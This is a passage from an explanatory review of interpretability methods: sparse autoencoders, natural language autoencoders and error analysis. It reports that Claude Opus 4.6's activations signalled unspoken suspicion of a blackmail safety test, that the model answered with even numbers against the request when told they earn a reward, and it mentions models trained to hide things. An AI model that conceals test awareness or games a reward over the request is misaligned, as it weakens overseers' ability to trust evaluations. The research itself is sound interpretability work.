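Sparse autoencoders can suggest features that nobody has proposed, but it is hard to tell whether the model itself has those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

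When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, and the normal ones scored 0.90. For editing specific facts, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. Good scores therefore don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the correct features. Trained features may still be better than random ones, because one restricted version could learn a good deal. It kept each direction at a cosine of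 at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which lets the direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to move towards a useful feature.

Most activation methods find common features and strong signals more easily. *Representation biases* warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study what is easy to detect and overlook other features that matter to behaviour. A weak signal can be important. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a set of internal patterns that it calls the J-space. They are smaller in magnitude than Claude's other representations, yet when researchers blocked them, Claude could still converse normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

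### States that never reach the output

The main advantage of activations is that they can reveal something the model never expresses. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder for this purpose in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original, so nobody has to supply a hypothesis or a label.

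In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails the engineer. In one transcript, Claude declined and said nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Studying its answers could not have revealed this, because a model may decline whether or not it suspects a test.

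The researchers could not observe what Claude believed, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected in three comparisons. For each transcript, they took 50 random positions in the response and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. Of 50 transcripts from people using Claude for programming, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned a test in its output. Next, the researchers changed the activations by adding or subtracting a direction that represents being tested. In all six evaluations, awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Awareness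 stayed the same or fell in every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The three results support one another, but none is conclusive. The text-writing model might detect a typical test question from the activations even if Claude had not concluded that it was being tested. Adding a direction shows that the descriptions respond to it, but doesn't show that Claude normally represents its situation that way. The percentages are also relative. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, because each transcript has 50 descriptions. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude openly expressed, apparently because the random positions often missed the relevant passage.

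Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable than their general theme. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false description can do that too, if the second model has learned which activation it stands for.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B relies on specific claims to reconstruct activations, by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative. Reconstruction was good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it detectably depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Fraser-Taliente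 and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur at several positions, because those themes are more often true.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information the model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, with almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Descriptions became less informative about a book's period after the first 100 training steps, although reconstruction kept improving.

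### What errors offer

Reading errors assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which it apparently was not. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number, such as 42. A confusion matrix would suggest that the model can't tell odd from even. When they altered its activations so that even numbers seemed to bring a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often. The effect was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

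If a model is answering in earnest, its errors have two advantages over its activations. Researchers can collect errors from any model that accepts questions, and a reliable pattern in them always reflects something that affects the output. Activation methods need an extra experiment to show that what they find affects the output.

In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), for example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. They could tell from these errors, without looking at activations,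 that the model had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of evidence directly. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. In some trials it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but it described the feature as causing the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the feature did cause it.

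This test favours behavioural evidence, because the right answer is a change in behaviour and the agent was not allowed to alter activations. Activation tools have done better in tests where researchers trained a model to hide something. In one such test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder could discover why a model misbehaved without seeing its training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Activations are therefore most useful when a model may be withholding something, and changing the prompt is most useful for finding what triggers a mistake.

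### A joint procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model confuses certain things because it represents them similarly. This claim concerns both behaviour and activations, so it needs evidence from both:

1. Collect errors, keeping the individual items and the answer probabilities where they are available.
2. Fit at least two rival models of the errors, each with response bias.
3. Use the fitted models to predict confusions that played no part in the fitting.
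4. Check whether ambiguous labels or similarity between the raw inputs explains the pattern equally well.
5. Look for the proposed structure in the activations.
6. Change that structure and check that the confusions change as predicted.

The second step matters because some answers are much more popular than others. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. They attribute the difference to how often each number appears in text. If all the errors were confusions between these two answers, the similarity choice model gives them a similarity of √(0.83 × 0.03 / (0.17 × 0.97)) = 0.39, and a bias towards "30" about 12.6 times as strong as the bias towards "29". Without the bias term, a researcher might conclude from the errors on 29 alone that GPT-4 can hardly distinguish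 the two numbers.

Held-out confusions show whether a model of the errors explains anything. With 16 classes, the choice model has 135 adjustable parameters (120 similarities and 15 independent biases) for 240 independent cells in the confusion table. It can fit many tables well, but it can't predict confusions for a pair left out of the fitting, because every pair has its own similarity. A model that computes similarity from five features chosen in advance needs only five weights and 15 biases, and it predicts every pair. If it predicts new pairs better than competing models, the features are worth looking for in the activations.

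An intervention is most informative when it tests a numerical prediction. Suppose a model has no bias between two answers and confuses them 20% of the time, which implies a similarity of 0.25. An intervention that halves the similarity should reduce the confusions to 0.125/1.125, or 11%, and leave unrelated confusions unchanged. An equally large change in a random direction should not have this effect. If unrelated confusions also fall, the researcher has probably changed something more general than the proposed feature.

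Published studies have completed different parts of this procedure:

| Study | Steps completed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caglar and colleagues, distorted photographs | 1 and 2 | No comparison with activations |
| Fröhlich and colleagues, image classes | 1, 5, and a check of the labels | They changed leaf colour in ten images, not the activations |
| Wong and colleagues, image classes | 1, 5 and part of 6 | They chose which feature to remove after seeing each error |
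| Levy and Geva, sums | 1 and 5 | They turned the digit circles while the model copied numbers, not while it added them |
| Savietto and colleagues, coloured shapes | 1, 5 and part of 3 | Steering changed descriptions, but they did not test whether it changed confusions |
| Schiekiera and colleagues, related words | 1 and 5, with choices instead of errors, and part of 4 | No intervention |

None of these studies completes all six steps. Wen and colleagues came close to the last step when they used carries decoded from Qwen3-4B to correct many of its wrong sums. Arithmetic is probably the easiest task on which to complete all six, because the proposed structures yield exact predictions. For example, raising the carry potential at one digit from 1.95 to 2.05 should make that digit too large by 1 and leave the others unchanged.
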